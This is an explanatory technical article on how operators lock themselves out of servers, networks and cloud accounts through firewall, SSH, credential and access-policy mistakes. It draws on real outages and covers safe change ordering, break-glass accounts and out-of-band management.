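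Operators can also lose control while the management connection still partly works, as happened at Google Cloud in 2019 and OpenAI in 2024. The table compares those two outages with the network lockouts and with Meta's more recent scheduler failure.

| Outage | What set it off | What failed in the access path | How operators regained control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud, June 2019 | Maintenance software stopped network control programs at several locations | Tools: they competed for bandwidth on the congested network | Some engineers travelled to secure facilities; engineers rebuilt lost configuration data |
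| Facebook, October 2021 | A maintenance command disconnected the backbone | Network route and name lookup; the backup access reportedly needed DNS too | Engineers entered the data centres |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Staff deleted a routing filter | Network route: the management network depended on the failed core | Staff travelled to central offices and equipment sites |
| Optus, November 2023 | A surge of routes triggered safety limits | Network route: about 90 routers disconnected from the core | Staff restarted about 100 devices at 14 locations |
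| OpenAI, December 2024 | A new monitoring service overloaded the control plane | Target: the control plane could not process commands; DNS then failed | Engineers reduced the load, added capacity and blocked access to the administrative interface |
| Meta scheduler failure, described in 2026 | A faulty update stopped a database that the scheduler needed | Tools: engineers needed the scheduler to reverse the update | Engineers started a temporary scheduler by hand |

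## Firewall, shell and interface changes that lock operators out of a host

The lockouts at Facebook, Rogers and Optus involved thousands of machines and took investigators a long time to explain. A single command can also lock operators out of one server, where each packet (a small unit of network data) is easy to trace.

### Two commands in the wrong order

The Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) filters network traffic, and administrators often set the filter with a program called iptables. According to its manual, Arch Linux's *IPTABLES(8)*, packets addressed to the server pass through a list of rules called the INPUT chain. The kernel compares each packet with the rules in order until one accepts or drops it. If none does, the kernel applies the chain's policy, which is either ACCEPT or DROP.

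Suppose a server has no rules and a policy of ACCEPT. Its administrator, connected over SSH, wants to block everything except SSH. She types two commands:

```
iptables -P INPUT DROP
iptables -A INPUT -p tcp --dport 22 -j ACCEPT
```

The first command changes the firewall's policy, and the second adds a rule that accepts TCP traffic to port 22, which SSH uses. Together they produce the firewall the operator wants, but she typed them in the wrong order.

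| Stage | Policy | Rules | A packet asking to open a new SSH connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | ACCEPT | None | No rule matches, so the policy accepts it |
| After the first command | DROP | None | No rule matches, so the policy drops it |
| After the second command | DROP | Accept TCP port 22 | The rule accepts it |

The server never receives the second command, because the new policy drops the incoming packets that carry it. The operator may still see a new prompt after the first command, since outgoing packets go through a different chain, but nothing she types will appear. If she tries to connect from another window, the attempt times out.

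If she adds the rule first, it changes nothing while the policy is ACCEPT, and it is already in place when the policy becomes DROP. Sending both commands on one line would work in either order, because the server receives the whole line before running any of it. But if the policy change comes first, a typing mistake in the second command would leave her with only the DROP policy.

Many administrators use ufw, a simpler program that writes these rules for them. It blocks incoming connections by default, so switching it on has the same effect as the first command above. Debian's *ufw* manual (2023) tells remote administrators to allow port 22 first. The program also asks for confirmation when someone switches it on over SSH, but an unattended script would normally skip that question with the `--force` option.

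Some automated tools leave changes to the default firewall policy to people. Datadog's *Set Default iptables Policy for Incoming Packets* describes a security check for servers whose default policy for incoming packets is not DROP. The check's automatic repair is disabled because changing a firewall over the network can lock the operator out.

### A surviving session can hide the lockout

Most working firewalls also have a rule that accepts packets from connections already open, which the kernel records in a table (connection tracking). If the administrator had added this rule first, her session would have stayed open under the DROP policy and she could have sent the second command.

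She may forget the second command and not notice, because her session still works and the firewall seems fine. After she logs out, her next login starts with a packet that belongs to no existing connection, so the server drops it. This may happen days later, when she no longer links it to the firewall change. The Linux kernel documentation's *Netfilter Conntrack Sysfs variables* shows that the kernel tracks an idle TCP connection for five days by default. It can also pick up connections that were opened before tracking began.

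Ubuntu's server guide once told readers to enable ufw before allowing SSH. In *unlcear if ufw can be enabled on remote servers before allowing ssh*, Guenzel asked whether this was safe on a server he could reach only through SSH. Doug Smythies replied that it was, because the open session would continue. A lockout would happen only if the session dropped between the two steps, which he called "extremely unlikely". He also found ufw's warning about disrupted connections misleading. But Debian's manual says that enabling ufw clears its rules and may drop existing connections. Even if Smythies is right about most cases, allowing SSH first takes no extra work and avoids relying on the open session to survive.

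### Flushing the rules, and forgetting IPv6

An administrator who suspects a firewall problem may run `iptables -F`, which deletes every rule but leaves the default policy in place. If that policy is DROP, the server then blocks all traffic, including her current session, because the rule that accepted it is gone. If the firewall was already blocking new logins, she loses the session she could have used to fix it.

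*Commands to allow SSH access in common firewalls*, a help page from the hosting company VPSDime, gives a one-line command that flushes the firewall rules and then sets the policy to ACCEPT. The command is meant for the provider's console. Someone who typed the two steps separately over SSH would lose the connection after the flush. Setting the policy to ACCEPT before flushing is safe whether the steps are run together or separately.

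Servers often have both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, and Linux keeps separate firewall rules for each. The `iptables` command changes only the IPv4 rules, while `ip6tables` changes the IPv6 rules. An administrator can therefore allow SSH over IPv4, test it successfully, and still have blocked a colleague or program that connects over IPv6. With ufw, `ufw allow 22` normally adds a rule for each protocol, but deleting a rule by its number removes only one of them.

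### Changes to the SSH server itself

The firewall may admit a connection that the SSH server, sshd, then refuses. The server reads its settings from a file when it starts.

Restarting sshd stops the running copy before starting a new one, and the new one will not start if the configuration file has a syntax error. An Ubuntu bug report, *restart doesn't test for syntax errors*, demonstrated this by adding a meaningless line to the file and restarting sshd. Port 22, which had been accepting connections, then refused them. An older startup script checked the file before stopping sshd, but Ubuntu lost that check when it changed its service manager.

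Operators can run the check by hand with `sshd -t`, which Ubuntu's *OpenSSH server* guide recommends before every restart. The command catches misspelled options, but it doesn't test whether an operator will be able to log in. If she turns off password logins without having set up a key, the file passes the check and she is still locked out. The tutorial *Harden SSH without locking yourself out* therefore has readers confirm that key login works before they disable other login methods.

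Key login relies on a private key on the administrator's computer and a matching public key in the server's `authorized_keys` file. If a script replaces that file with a list that omits her key, her current session continues but her next login fails. By default, sshd also ignores the file if other users can write to it, so a careless change of permissions across a home folder can have the same effect as deleting the keys, even though they are intact.

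Failing to restart sshd can also lock operators out. In July 2024, version 9.8 of OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, split the server into two programs. After the upgrade, the old copy still running could not accept new connections until someone restarted it, so anyone who logged out without restarting it was locked out. Arch Linux told administrators of remote machines to restart it immediately (*The sshd service needs to be restarted after upgrading to openssh-9.8p1*), and Alpine Linux gave the same instruction to users of its development version (*Restart required for sshd after update to 9.8_p1 on edge*, 2024).

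### Banning the administrator

Many internet servers run Fail2ban, a program that blocks an address after repeated failed logins, to counter constant attempts to guess passwords. A sample configuration in Akamai's *Using Fail2ban to Secure Your Server* bans an address for ten minutes after three failures within ten minutes, and exempts only the server itself. An administrator who forgets a password can wait out the ban, but if a whole office shares one public address, a backup script with an outdated password can get everyone there banned, then do it again when the ban expires.

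The usual remedy is to exempt the administrator's address from bans. This works only while the address stays the same, and many home internet addresses change from time to time. The instructions for adding an exemption in YunoHost, a system for running home servers, therefore overstate the protection with the phrase "no more risks of banning yourself".

Since version 9.8, OpenSSH itself has also penalised such addresses by default. The penalties can be short, but they are hard to diagnose. In *No logging of penalised clients by default?*, a user on the project's mailing list found a 19-second penalty only after making the logs more detailed. Another thread, *Call for testing*, quotes the manual as saying that the server normally cancels some penalties early when too many addresses have them at once. In an optional stricter mode, it instead refuses everyone who is not on an exemption list,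 so an attacker with enough addresses could shut out the administrator too.

### Addresses and routes

If an administrator changes the server's address, her open session breaks because its packets still go to the old address. If she deletes the default route, which the server uses to reach distant networks, her packets arrive but the server can't send replies back to her. A machine on the same local network can usually still connect because its traffic doesn't need that route.

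On 8 March 2023, the monitoring company Datadog lost network contact with more than 60 percent of its servers. Bernaille (2023), in *2023-03-08 incident*, traced the cause to an automatic security update that restarted a program that manages network settings. When it started, a recent version of that program deleted any routing rules it did not recognise. One of the deleted rules identified the packets addressed to the server itself. Without it, servers sent their own incoming traffic back out to the network.

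Datadog had run this version for months without trouble because the program normally started only on new servers, which had no such rules to lose. It also released its own changes in stages, a week to a month apart, but Ubuntu's automatic updates bypassed those stages and ran on every server, across several cloud providers, between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC.

On Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, the disconnected servers kept running, and engineers recovered them with their disks intact by restarting them through the providers' control systems. On AWS, automatic repair treated the servers as broken and replaced them. This brought many services back quickly, but it destroyed the data on the old servers' local disks. The AWS regions were much harder to recover because Datadog had to rebuild that data from backups and other sources.

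### Laravel Forge and the rule it cannot restore

Laravel Forge manages servers over SSH and lets customers add and delete firewall rules from a web page. A customer who deletes the SSH rule can't add it back from that page, because Forge can no longer connect to the server.

In *Cannot SSH to my server, after deleting the SSH firewall rule*, a customer, superfive33, realized just after deleting the rule that they could no longer connect over SSH. Running `ufw allow 22` in the hosting company's emergency console fixed the problem.

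Laravel tells customers never to delete the SSH rule, but other firewall changes can also cut off Forge's access. Forge lets customers restrict a rule to particular addresses, so someone who limits SSH to the office would keep their own access but block Forge. It also places deny rules above allow rules, so a broad deny rule on port 22 would block Forge even if the SSH rule remained. Forge would be safer if it refused any change that blocks its own connection.

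### pfSense's anti-lockout rule

The anti-lockout rule in pfSense keeps the firewall's control page open to the local network, whatever other rules the administrator writes. According to Netgate's *Rule Methodology*, it also covers the firewall's SSH port if SSH is on, and it still applies if the administrator moves the control page to another port.

pfSense's anti-lockout rule protects only some routes into the firewall, and normally not the one a remote administrator uses. The exception, according to pfSense's *Admin Access*, is a firewall with only one network connection, where the rule applies to that connection. On a firewall with several local networks, the rule has covered only one of them. In *Extend the anti-lockout feature to all LAN interfaces*, Marcos M (2026) proposed covering them all, with version 26.10 of the commercial edition as the target. When upgraded, existing installations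 would get an equivalent ordinary rule, which an administrator could presumably delete.

The anti-lockout rule can also disappear without anyone disabling it. In a forum thread, *Strange case of the disappearing anti-lockout rule*, a contributor explained that if someone sets a gateway (a router leading to other networks) on the local connection, pfSense treats that connection as facing the internet and stops applying the rule. The rule is also missing when the firewall's rules fail to load. Even when the rule is active, it only lets people connect; they still need a password, and too many wrong guesses will get their address blocked.

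Netgate, which develops pfSense, recommends that security-conscious organisations turn off the anti-lockout rule, because it lets any computer on the local network try to log in to the firewall. Netgate advises them to first write rules that admit only trusted machines or, better, a separate management network. If those rules are wrong, an operator can turn the anti-lockout rule back on by resetting the local address at the firewall's console, even to the same value.

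### A safe order of operations

The safe order is to allow the new way in, then restrict the old one, and to keep the current session open until a new connection has worked. For the firewall in the example, this means:

1. Check that the provider's console works and that you know the password it needs.
2. Add the rules that allow SSH, for both IPv4 and IPv6.
3. Change the policy to DROP.
4. Leave the current session open and connect again from another window.
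5. If that works, save the rules and close the old session. If it doesn't, use the old session to undo the change.

The tutorial *Change sshd configuration safely* follows the same pattern, with a syntax check before the new settings take effect. It recommends reloading sshd, which makes the running program reread its settings, rather than restarting it. The OpenSSH 9.8 upgrade was an exception because it required a restart.

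The test in step 4 has to use a new TCP connection. Ubuntu describes a popular time-saving setting that lets several SSH sessions share one TCP connection. With it on, a second window can open through the old connection, so the test appears to pass even though the firewall would block a new one. Adding `-S none` to the `ssh` command prevents sharing, and `-4` or `-6` selects IPv4 or IPv6. A successful test shows only that the host accepts connections from where the test was run, not that Forge or a colleague at home can get in.

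Rules in iptables exist only in memory until someone saves them. If an operator saves the DROP policy but not the rule that allows SSH, the server will stay reachable until its next reboot and then lock everyone out.

The same order can work for a change of address. An administrator can often add the new address, connect through it, and only then remove the old one. If the two addresses can't coexist, she can use a tool such as `netplan try`, which restores the previous settings unless someone confirms the new ones.

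### Getting back into a locked host

If the firewall rules were never saved, rebooting from the provider's control panel may restore access, because the faulty rules exist only in memory, which a reboot clears. DigitalOcean's *How to Troubleshoot SSH Protocol Issues* advises taking a snapshot, a copy of the server's disk, before any reboot in case rebooting makes matters worse.

Otherwise, the usual way in is the provider's console. Running `iptables -I INPUT -p tcp --dport 22 -j ACCEPT` there would restore SSH access to the example server. The `-I` option puts the rule at the top of the list, ahead of any rule that drops the same traffic, whereas `-A` would put it at the bottom. DigitalOcean customers who have lost the root password, which the console requires, can reset it from the control panel.

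A console login also requires the server to start normally. If it can't, the administrator may be able to use a rescue boot, which some providers offer. This starts the machine from a separate small system so the administrator can open the ordinary disk and correct its files. If a pfSense firewall's password is forgotten and its console is locked, someone on site can reboot it into single-user mode, a minimal state that gives administrator access without a login. They can then reset the password and reboot again.

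Some damage is too widespread to repair this way. If a command accidentally changes permissions across the whole disk, for example, DigitalOcean advises customers to copy off what data they can and build a new server.

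## Revoked credentials and access policies that remove their own administrators

An administrator can connect to a system and log in, but the system may still reject every change she tries to make. If everyone who could restore her permission has lost theirs too, no one can fix the problem, even though nothing in the system has malfunctioned.

Connectivity is the ability to deliver a request to a system, while authority is permission to have the system carry it out. On a single server, the provider's console usually restores both, because anyone who logs in there as root can change anything. Cloud services control the two separately. For example, each AWS encryption key has its own policy, which even someone with administrator permissions may be unable to read or change, according to AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site.

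Changing permissions in a cloud account is itself an action that needs permission, so one change can leave nobody able to make the next.

### Four ways to lose authority

The simplest way to lose the access needed to reverse an action is to revoke the credential in use. Suppose a maintenance program logs in to AWS with an access key, a pair of codes that works like a username and password for software. If the program deletes its own key while clearing out old ones, AWS will reject its next request, so it can't issue itself a replacement. This is a self-locking action for the program, but it is one for the company only if nobody else has an administrator's login. An operator who deletes her own SSH key from a server is in the same position, but only for that server.

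An organisation can also remove its last administrator. Microsoft describes several ways this can happen in Entra ID, the service that handles staff logins for many companies. Entra's most powerful role is Global Administrator, and Microsoft prevents anyone from deleting the last account that holds it. But many companies copy their accounts into Entra from their own servers, and Microsoft doesn't prevent someone from deleting or disabling the last administrator's account on those servers.

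A company can lose all its working administrators without deleting any, through a combination of settings that are each reasonable alone. Many companies make administrator roles "eligible" as a security measure, which means that people have no special powers until they activate the role, sometimes with a colleague's approval. If the company hasn't chosen any approvers, administrators whose roles are already active must approve requests. If every role is only eligible, there are no such administrators, so nobody can approve the first activation.

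AWS warns of a similar accident with tags, the labels that customers attach to their cloud resources. If an administrator's access to an encryption key depends on the tag `Project=Alpha`, the administrator loses that access when somebody deletes or edits the tag. The person tidying the tags may not know that the tags control access.

A policy can also deny access to everyone, including its author. In AWS, a denial overrides any permissions a user has, so an administrator who denies access to everyone except a short list of users loses her own access if she leaves herself off the list. In *Not able to delete a S3 bucket*, a customer described a rule like this on a bucket, a container for files in AWS's storage service, S3. The customer could not list the bucket's contents, empty it or delete it, even as the root user, the login that comes with every AWS account and normally has full access.

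When the identity system fails, users keep their permissions but can't prove who they are. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes a case where an outage of a company's identity provider, the service behind its single sign-on, locks engineers out of the Kubernetes clusters they need to reach to fix it. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* notes that a change to the settings connecting the provider to the cloud can also stop people logging in, even when the provider is working. AWS's *Break glass access* adds the case of a security incident at the provider, when responders may have to stop trusting its logins while they need to log in themselves.

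### After a key leaks

Suppose a developer accidentally publishes an AWS access key in a public code repository. The key belongs to the company's repair program, which restarts failed servers and delivers new settings and passwords to other software. An hour later, a stranger starts using the key.

If a company revokes a compromised key before replacing it, the unauthorized user loses access at once, but so does the repair program that would normally have delivered the replacement. Someone with another login then has to deliver it by hand, and if nobody has one, the company has locked itself out.

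The alternative is to replace the key first. Ilac, a software manager at AWS, gives the usual order:

1. Create a second key.
2. Move every application to it and check that they work.
3. Make the old key inactive.
4. Check the applications again.
5. Delete the old key.

If the company has overlooked an application, it can quickly undo step 3 by switching the inactive key back on. But the attacker keeps access through the first two steps, so if moving the applications takes 40 minutes, the attacker has another 40 minutes. If the key can create other keys, the attacker can use that time to make one, and revoking the original will no longer shut the attacker out.

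Replacing stolen credentials slowly or incompletely can leave attackers with access, as happened in 2026 to Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. In late February, attackers stole a privileged token, a credential used by software, from the project. The team replaced its credentials on 1 March, but Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the team missed some that still worked. NVD's *CVE-2026-33634 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, notes that the team had not revoked all the credentials at the same time. The attackers could therefore have used a valid token to steal the replacements as the team issued them. On 19 March, they published a version of Trivy that stole credentials from the people who ran it.

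Creating a new credential before deleting the old one can also go wrong if nobody checks that the new one is in use. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes a routine replacement of the credentials that Cloudflare's file-storage service, R2, used to reach its own storage. Engineers created new credentials but left an option out of the installation command, so the credentials went to a development copy of the service instead of the live one. At 20:37 UTC, they deleted the old credentials, which the live service was still using.

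The deletion took time to spread, and R2 seemed healthy for another hour. Then, for 67 minutes, all file writes and about 35 percent of reads failed. Engineers suspected the credentials and installed another new set at 22:30, but left out the same option again. At 22:36 they found the mistake in the live service's release history, and they fixed it by 22:45.

R2 had lost access to its storage, but the engineers still had access to R2, so the repair took only nine minutes once they understood the problem. They had mistakenly relied on whether the service appeared healthy. Cloudflare now requires engineers to confirm from the storage system's logs that the new credential is in use before they delete the old one.

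### Which order to use

GitHub, a code-hosting service, advises companies to cut off access immediately if the attacker is still active, and says they may have more time to plan if the break-in appears to be over. AWS re:Post's *How do I troubleshoot unusual resource activity in my AWS account?* likewise tells customers to deactivate the compromised key before they investigate. For tokens found in code, GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) suggests considering replacement first to avoid breaking automated work.

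In the example, a stranger is already using the key, so the company should revoke it immediately if someone has a separate login that can restore the repair program. If nobody does, the company should create that login first, which should take minutes, whereas moving every application could take hours. Replacing the key before revoking it makes sense when no stranger appears to have used it, it can't create other credentials or destroy anything important, and the team can finish quickly. The evidence is often unclear, and GitHub advises treating the threat as real in that case.

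When attackers compromised Drift, a customer-chat tool connected to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, Cloudflare first cut off access by disabling that connection and disconnecting every other outside tool from Salesforce. It also issued new secrets. Losing a chat tool presumably did little to slow the repair. Revoking every credential is much more disruptive. GitHub lets some large customers delete all their users' tokens and keys at once, but warns that this "will break automations" and should be reserved for major incidents.

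A company can also restrict a stolen key before replacing it. AWS re:Post's *Credential Cleanup Procedure* begins with a policy that stops the compromised user from creating or changing credentials. If the attacker has opened temporary sessions, a second policy cancels them. The company then replaces the credentials and lifts the first policy, but keeps the second for 36 hours so that an old session can't start working again. Until the company replaces the key, the attacker can still use it for anything else it allows, such as reading files. The published policy also misspells one of the actions it is meant to deny, so copying it exactly leaves that action available.

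Many cloud applications use temporary sessions instead of permanent keys. If an attacker has stolen a session, denying all actions to the application's role (the set of permissions it uses) would stop the attacker, but the Cloud Security Alliance points out that it would also stop the application. Cancelling only existing sessions lets the application resume once it gets a new one, but this helps only if the attacker can't get a new one too.

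Outsiders may restrict or revoke a credential before the company has decided the order of its remediation steps. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Known compromised IAM user access key*, when AWS learns that a key has leaked, it attaches a policy to the affected user that blocks commonly abused actions, such as starting servers. An attacker can still do a lot of damage under this policy, which also stops a repair program using the same key from starting replacement servers. GitHub lets anyone who has the text of a leaked token submit it for revocation.

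Companies can replace passwords and keys faster by keeping them in a vault, a central store from which applications retrieve them. HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets* explains that applications using its vault receive the new password the next time they request it or reconnect, unless they keep their own copy. The program that replaces credentials should also log in with a credential that no other application uses, so that the company doesn't have to disable that credential when another application leaks its own.

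### What the providers' lockout checks prove

AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which stores customers' encryption keys, checks for one kind of lockout. According to AWS's *PutKeyPolicy*, KMS rejects a new key policy unless it allows the person or program submitting it to change the policy again. KMS runs the same check when someone creates a key.

A caller can skip the check by setting `BypassPolicyLockoutSafetyCheck` to true. AWS advises doing this only when the caller means to give up its own ability to change the policy, which is sometimes what a company wants. Classmethod (2024), a Japanese cloud consultancy, gives the example of user B trying to install a policy that leaves only user A in charge. AWS rejects the change even if A is available and everyone agrees. At the time, AWS's web console had no option to skip the check, so B would have had to use the command line. Skipping the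 check also removes its protection against mistakes, and according to AWS re:Post, the key may become unmanageable if the new policy doesn't name a valid user or role.

A policy that passes the KMS check can still cause a lockout later. Suppose a set-up program creates a temporary role and uses it to make an encryption key whose policy names only that role. The check passes because the role exists and can change the policy. The program then deletes the role during clean-up, and nobody can manage the key. Creating another role with the same name doesn't help, because AWS gives it a different internal identifier.

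The check also examines only the key's new policy. AWS explains elsewhere that a separate policy in the account can deny access to a key even when the key's own policy allows it. An administrator blocked this way could apparently pass the check and still be unable to make the next change.

The usual protection against losing control of a key when the caller is deleted is to include the account itself in the key's policy, as AWS does by default. This gives control to the account's administrators, including the root user, which nobody can delete without closing the account.

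AWS's *PutBucketPolicy* describes a setting, `x-amz-confirm-remove-self-bucket-access`, that callers use to confirm they want to give up their own permission to change an S3 bucket's policy. The confirmation doesn't show that anyone else can restore access, and it doesn't protect against mistakes in a script that always includes it.

S3 customers have a stronger protection because the root user can read, replace or delete a bucket's policy even if the policy explicitly denies root access. The customer with the undeletable bucket could probably have removed the policy as root and then deleted the bucket. However, restrictions set by a parent organisation, or on a private network connection to S3, can block the root user too.

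| Protection | What it establishes | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KMS policy check | The new key policy lets the caller change it again | Later deletion of the caller; changes to tags; denials in other policies |
| S3 confirmation | The caller has agreed to lose its own access | Whether anyone else can restore it |
| S3 root exception | The bucket's own policy can't stop the root user from replacing it | Organisation or network restrictions on root; a lost root login |
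| Entra's last-administrator rule | Nobody can delete the last Global Administrator within Entra | Deletion on the company's own servers; roles that nobody can activate |

### Break-glass accounts

A break-glass account is an emergency login that an organisation keeps outside its normal identity system and uses only when that system fails. The name comes from breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm.

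Microsoft recommends at least two emergency administrator accounts for every organisation that uses Entra. They should exist only in Entra, so that a fault on the organisation's own servers can't disable them, and their Global Administrator role should be permanently active. They should use a different login method from the organisation's other administrators, such as a physical security key if the others approve logins on their phones. Microsoft also recommends exempting the accounts from any rule that could block a login, since such a rule might lock them out during an emergency.

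The security keys should be kept in fireproof safes in separate places, accessible to several authorised people. Every login should trigger an alert and a review. At least every 90 days, and whenever IT staff change, someone should log in with each account, carry out an administrative task, and check that the alert arrives.

Emergency accounts need testing partly because providers change their rules. NVISO (2024) warned that from 15 October 2024, Microsoft would require a second proof of identity to log in to its main administration pages, even from emergency accounts. A company that had put a password in a safe and forgotten about it could have found during an outage that the password was no longer enough. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that organisations that don't test these accounts may discover in a crisis that the credentials have expired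 or someone has disabled the accounts.

An emergency login may also have dependencies that aren't obvious. AWS describes one that works when AWS's single sign-on service fails but still needs the company's outside identity provider. AWS suggests a separate break-glass login for companies that don't want to depend on that provider. Companies have to set up either kind in advance, because they may not have the access to create it during an outage.

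AWS reports that a payment-technology company tested emergency access across more than 50 accounts before moving its Kubernetes clusters from one AWS organisation to another. The move caused no lockouts, which AWS attributes to the tested emergency route. The tests give good reason to believe the route worked, but a move without lockouts is weak evidence that the company needed it.

These accounts are a security risk because they permanently hold Global Administrator powers and are exempt from many of the rules that restrict other users. Whoever steals one can take over the organisation. Microsoft tries to limit this risk with physical keys, alerts and a requirement to use specially secured computers. These measures make theft much harder, but an alert arrives only after someone has logged in, and an attacker could do serious damage before anyone responds.

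Opinion is more divided on whether an application, as well as a person, should have a standing emergency login. *Service Principal as a ‘Plan B’ emergency access break-glass account* (2025) proposes one as a backup, with a private key that never leaves a hardware device, an alert on every login and an independent check that the monitoring works. A poll for the post drew 817 votes and showed no clear consensus. The application's login could help if a new rule blocked every human account, but it would also give attackers another all-powerful credential to steal.

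### When only the provider can help

*Unable to delete the KMS Customer managed keys* quotes an answer outlining how AWS Support restores access to a KMS key that even the root user can't manage. The owner creates a user with a specified name that includes the key's identifier. AWS calls the phone number on the account as part of a one-time code check, confirms that the key is inaccessible, and then restores access. Without these precautions, an attacker could use the process to take over someone else's key. However, an out-of-date phone number could delay the recovery.

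AWS Support can restore control of a KMS key only while the key exists. KMS deletes a key 7 to 30 days after a customer schedules its deletion, and the customer can cancel during that time. Once the key is deleted, AWS can't recover it. Scheduling and cancelling require separate permissions, so a badly written policy could let an administrator schedule a deletion but not cancel it.

Losing a login key is less serious than losing an encryption key. If a fire destroys the security key for a break-glass account, another administrator can register a new one. But a new encryption key can't decrypt existing data, so if every copy of the original key is gone, the data is lost even though the files are still on the disk.

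## Out-of-band management: how a separate path works and how it fails

A break-glass account gives an administrator permission to repair a system, but she still needs a connection to it. Out-of-band management provides one that doesn't run over the ordinary network. It can be as small as a modem attached to one router or as large as a second network with equipment in every building.

### What each kind of connection can do

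Larger routers and switches often have a network port reserved for management. The port connects to the processor that runs the device's software and bypasses the chips that forward customers' traffic, so an operator can still log in when those chips or the ordinary routes have failed. To use these ports, a company builds a management network with its own switches and routers. Cisco's *Out of band best practices* also lists jump servers among the usual components. Administrators log in to these tightly secured machines first and reach everything else from them.

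A console server connects to the serial ports of nearby equipment. A serial port sends text over a cable and needs no network address, so it works even on a router whose network settings are all wrong. The operator reaches the console server over a line from outside the company's network, formerly a dial-up modem and now often a cellular link or another internet provider. Dutt and Sinn, in *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On*, write that many devices restrict certain sensitive functions to the console port as a security measure, so that the user must have a physical connection.

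Almost every server contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard. According to CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, a BMC works independently of the server's operating system, even when the server is shut down. An operator can use it to check sensors, read logs, switch the power off and on, and open a console (iTnews, *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*). An administrator who has blocked port 22 on her own server could delete the firewall rule from that console.

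A hosting company's web console does much the same for a rented server. The customer needs only a browser, but depends on the hosting company's network and login system.

| Connection | If the device's operating system has crashed | If the ordinary network is down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management port on its own network | Usually no help, because the port needs that software | Full control, if the management network is truly separate |
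| Console server with an outside line | Can show error messages and often the start-up process | Full control |
| Server's BMC | Can restart the server and show its console and logs | Full control, if the BMC has a separate connection |
| Hosting company's web console | Can show the server's output; the control panel can restart it | Works if the fault is in the customer's server, but not if the hosting company's own network is down |

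### What the two paths must not share

A second path is useful only if it still works after the first one breaks. It should not depend on the same network route, DNS, login system, power supply, staff devices or building access as the equipment it is used to recover. Following an engineer through an emergency login can reveal shared dependencies.

Suppose a phone company's core network fails at 3 a.m. The company has a console server with a cellular link in each data centre. The engineer on call has to:

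1. Receive the alert on her phone.
2. Connect her laptop to the internet at home.
3. Look up the console server's address in DNS.
4. Log in through single sign-on and confirm with a code on her phone.
5. Reach the console server over its cellular link.
6. Open the router's serial port and type the repair.

If an engineer's employer provides her phone and home internet, as Rogers did for most of its staff, she may never see the alert. If the DNS or login servers are behind the failed core, she can't find the console server or can't log in to it. The cellular link is useless if it runs on the company's own mobile network. If the console server shares a power strip with the router, one electrical fault can disable both. She can still drive to the data centre, but its door locks may also depend on the network.

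The team also has to be able to talk. Toonk recommends that each team keep a separate chat channel for emergencies and suggests WhatsApp. WhatsApp would suit most companies, but at Facebook in October 2021 it would have failed along with the company's other services.

The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) warns about companies that separate management traffic from ordinary traffic but use the same login and logging servers for both. The agency worries that an intruder who takes over the login server can cross from one network to the other. An outage of that server would also lock the company's own staff out of both networks.

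Most backup paths share some parts with the primary path, but some of those parts matter only for certain faults. A shared power supply does no harm when the problem is a bad firewall rule, but it does when the command switches off power. Both paths always lead to the same target, so a second connection to OpenAI's overloaded control plane in 2024 would have reached the same servers, which still could not have processed the request.

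### The arithmetic of a shared dependency

A hypothetical example shows how much independence matters. Suppose a backup path is down 5 percent of the time for reasons of its own, such as a dead modem, and a bad change has just cut the ordinary path. If the backup is independent of whatever the change broke, the chance of a lockout is 5 percent. If the backup needs DNS and the change removed DNS, a lockout is nearly certain, because the engineer can get in only if someone wrote the addresses down.

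Most backup paths share some parts with the ordinary path, so some bad changes would break both and others wouldn't. When a change cuts the ordinary path, let *s* be the chance that it also removes something the backup needs, and *b* the chance that the backup was already out of order. The chance of a lockout is then *s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

| Chance that the change also disables the backup (*s*) | Lockout risk if the backup is out of order 5% of the time | Lockout risk if it is out of order 1% of the time |
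| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 24% | about 21% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, buying better equipment cuts the backup's own faults by four-fifths but lowers the risk of a lockout by only about three percentage points. Keeping the old equipment but removing the shared dependency lowers that risk from 24 percent to 5 percent. A company that records only how often its backup link is up would miss this, because *s* can be observed only when the main network fails.

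### A management network on the same cables

Large network providers began building separate internet-style networks for management in the late 1990s. In RFC 8368, part of the Internet Engineering Task Force's series of technical standards and advice, Eckert and Behringer describe a cheaper alternative. *An Autonomic Control Plane (ACP)*, published later as RFC 8994 by Eckert, Behringer and Bjarnason, gives the detailed design. An autonomic network configures and manages itself.

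The design addresses a weakness in how companies normally set up networks. Engineers work outward from a control centre, because they can't reach a new router until every router between it and the centre is working. Any later change to routes, addresses or filters can cut off everything further out. Eckert and colleagues quote an official report on one such outage, in which engineers disabled a link and almost immediately realised they had misdiagnosed the problem. They couldn't restore the link remotely because their tools "relied on the same paths they had just disabled."

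The autonomic control plane sends management traffic over the same cables as ordinary traffic, but through a network that the devices build themselves:

1. Each device receives a certificate, a digital identity document that the company's other devices can check. It also contains the device's address on the management network.
2. The device creates a virtual router inside itself, with a routing table separate from the one for ordinary traffic.
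3. It looks for neighbours on all its ports. For this it uses link-local addresses, which need no prior set-up and work only between directly connected devices.
4. Two neighbours check each other's certificates and, if both belong to the same group, open an encrypted tunnel.
5. The devices tell one another which addresses they can reach, so that a message can cross the whole network one tunnel at a time.

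Apart from a few special connections, none of this appears in a device's configuration, so an engineer tidying up configuration files can't accidentally delete it the way Rogers' staff deleted their routing filter.

This network should survive wrong routes, wrong addresses and firewall rules that block everything, including the engineer's own session. It should also survive cables plugged into the wrong ports, as long as a chain of cables still joins the devices. It can't survive a cut in the only cable to a site, and switching off a port can also affect it. Devices without valid certificates can't join. Where the path crosses equipment that doesn't support the design, someone has to set up a connection by hand, and it depends on ordinary routing.

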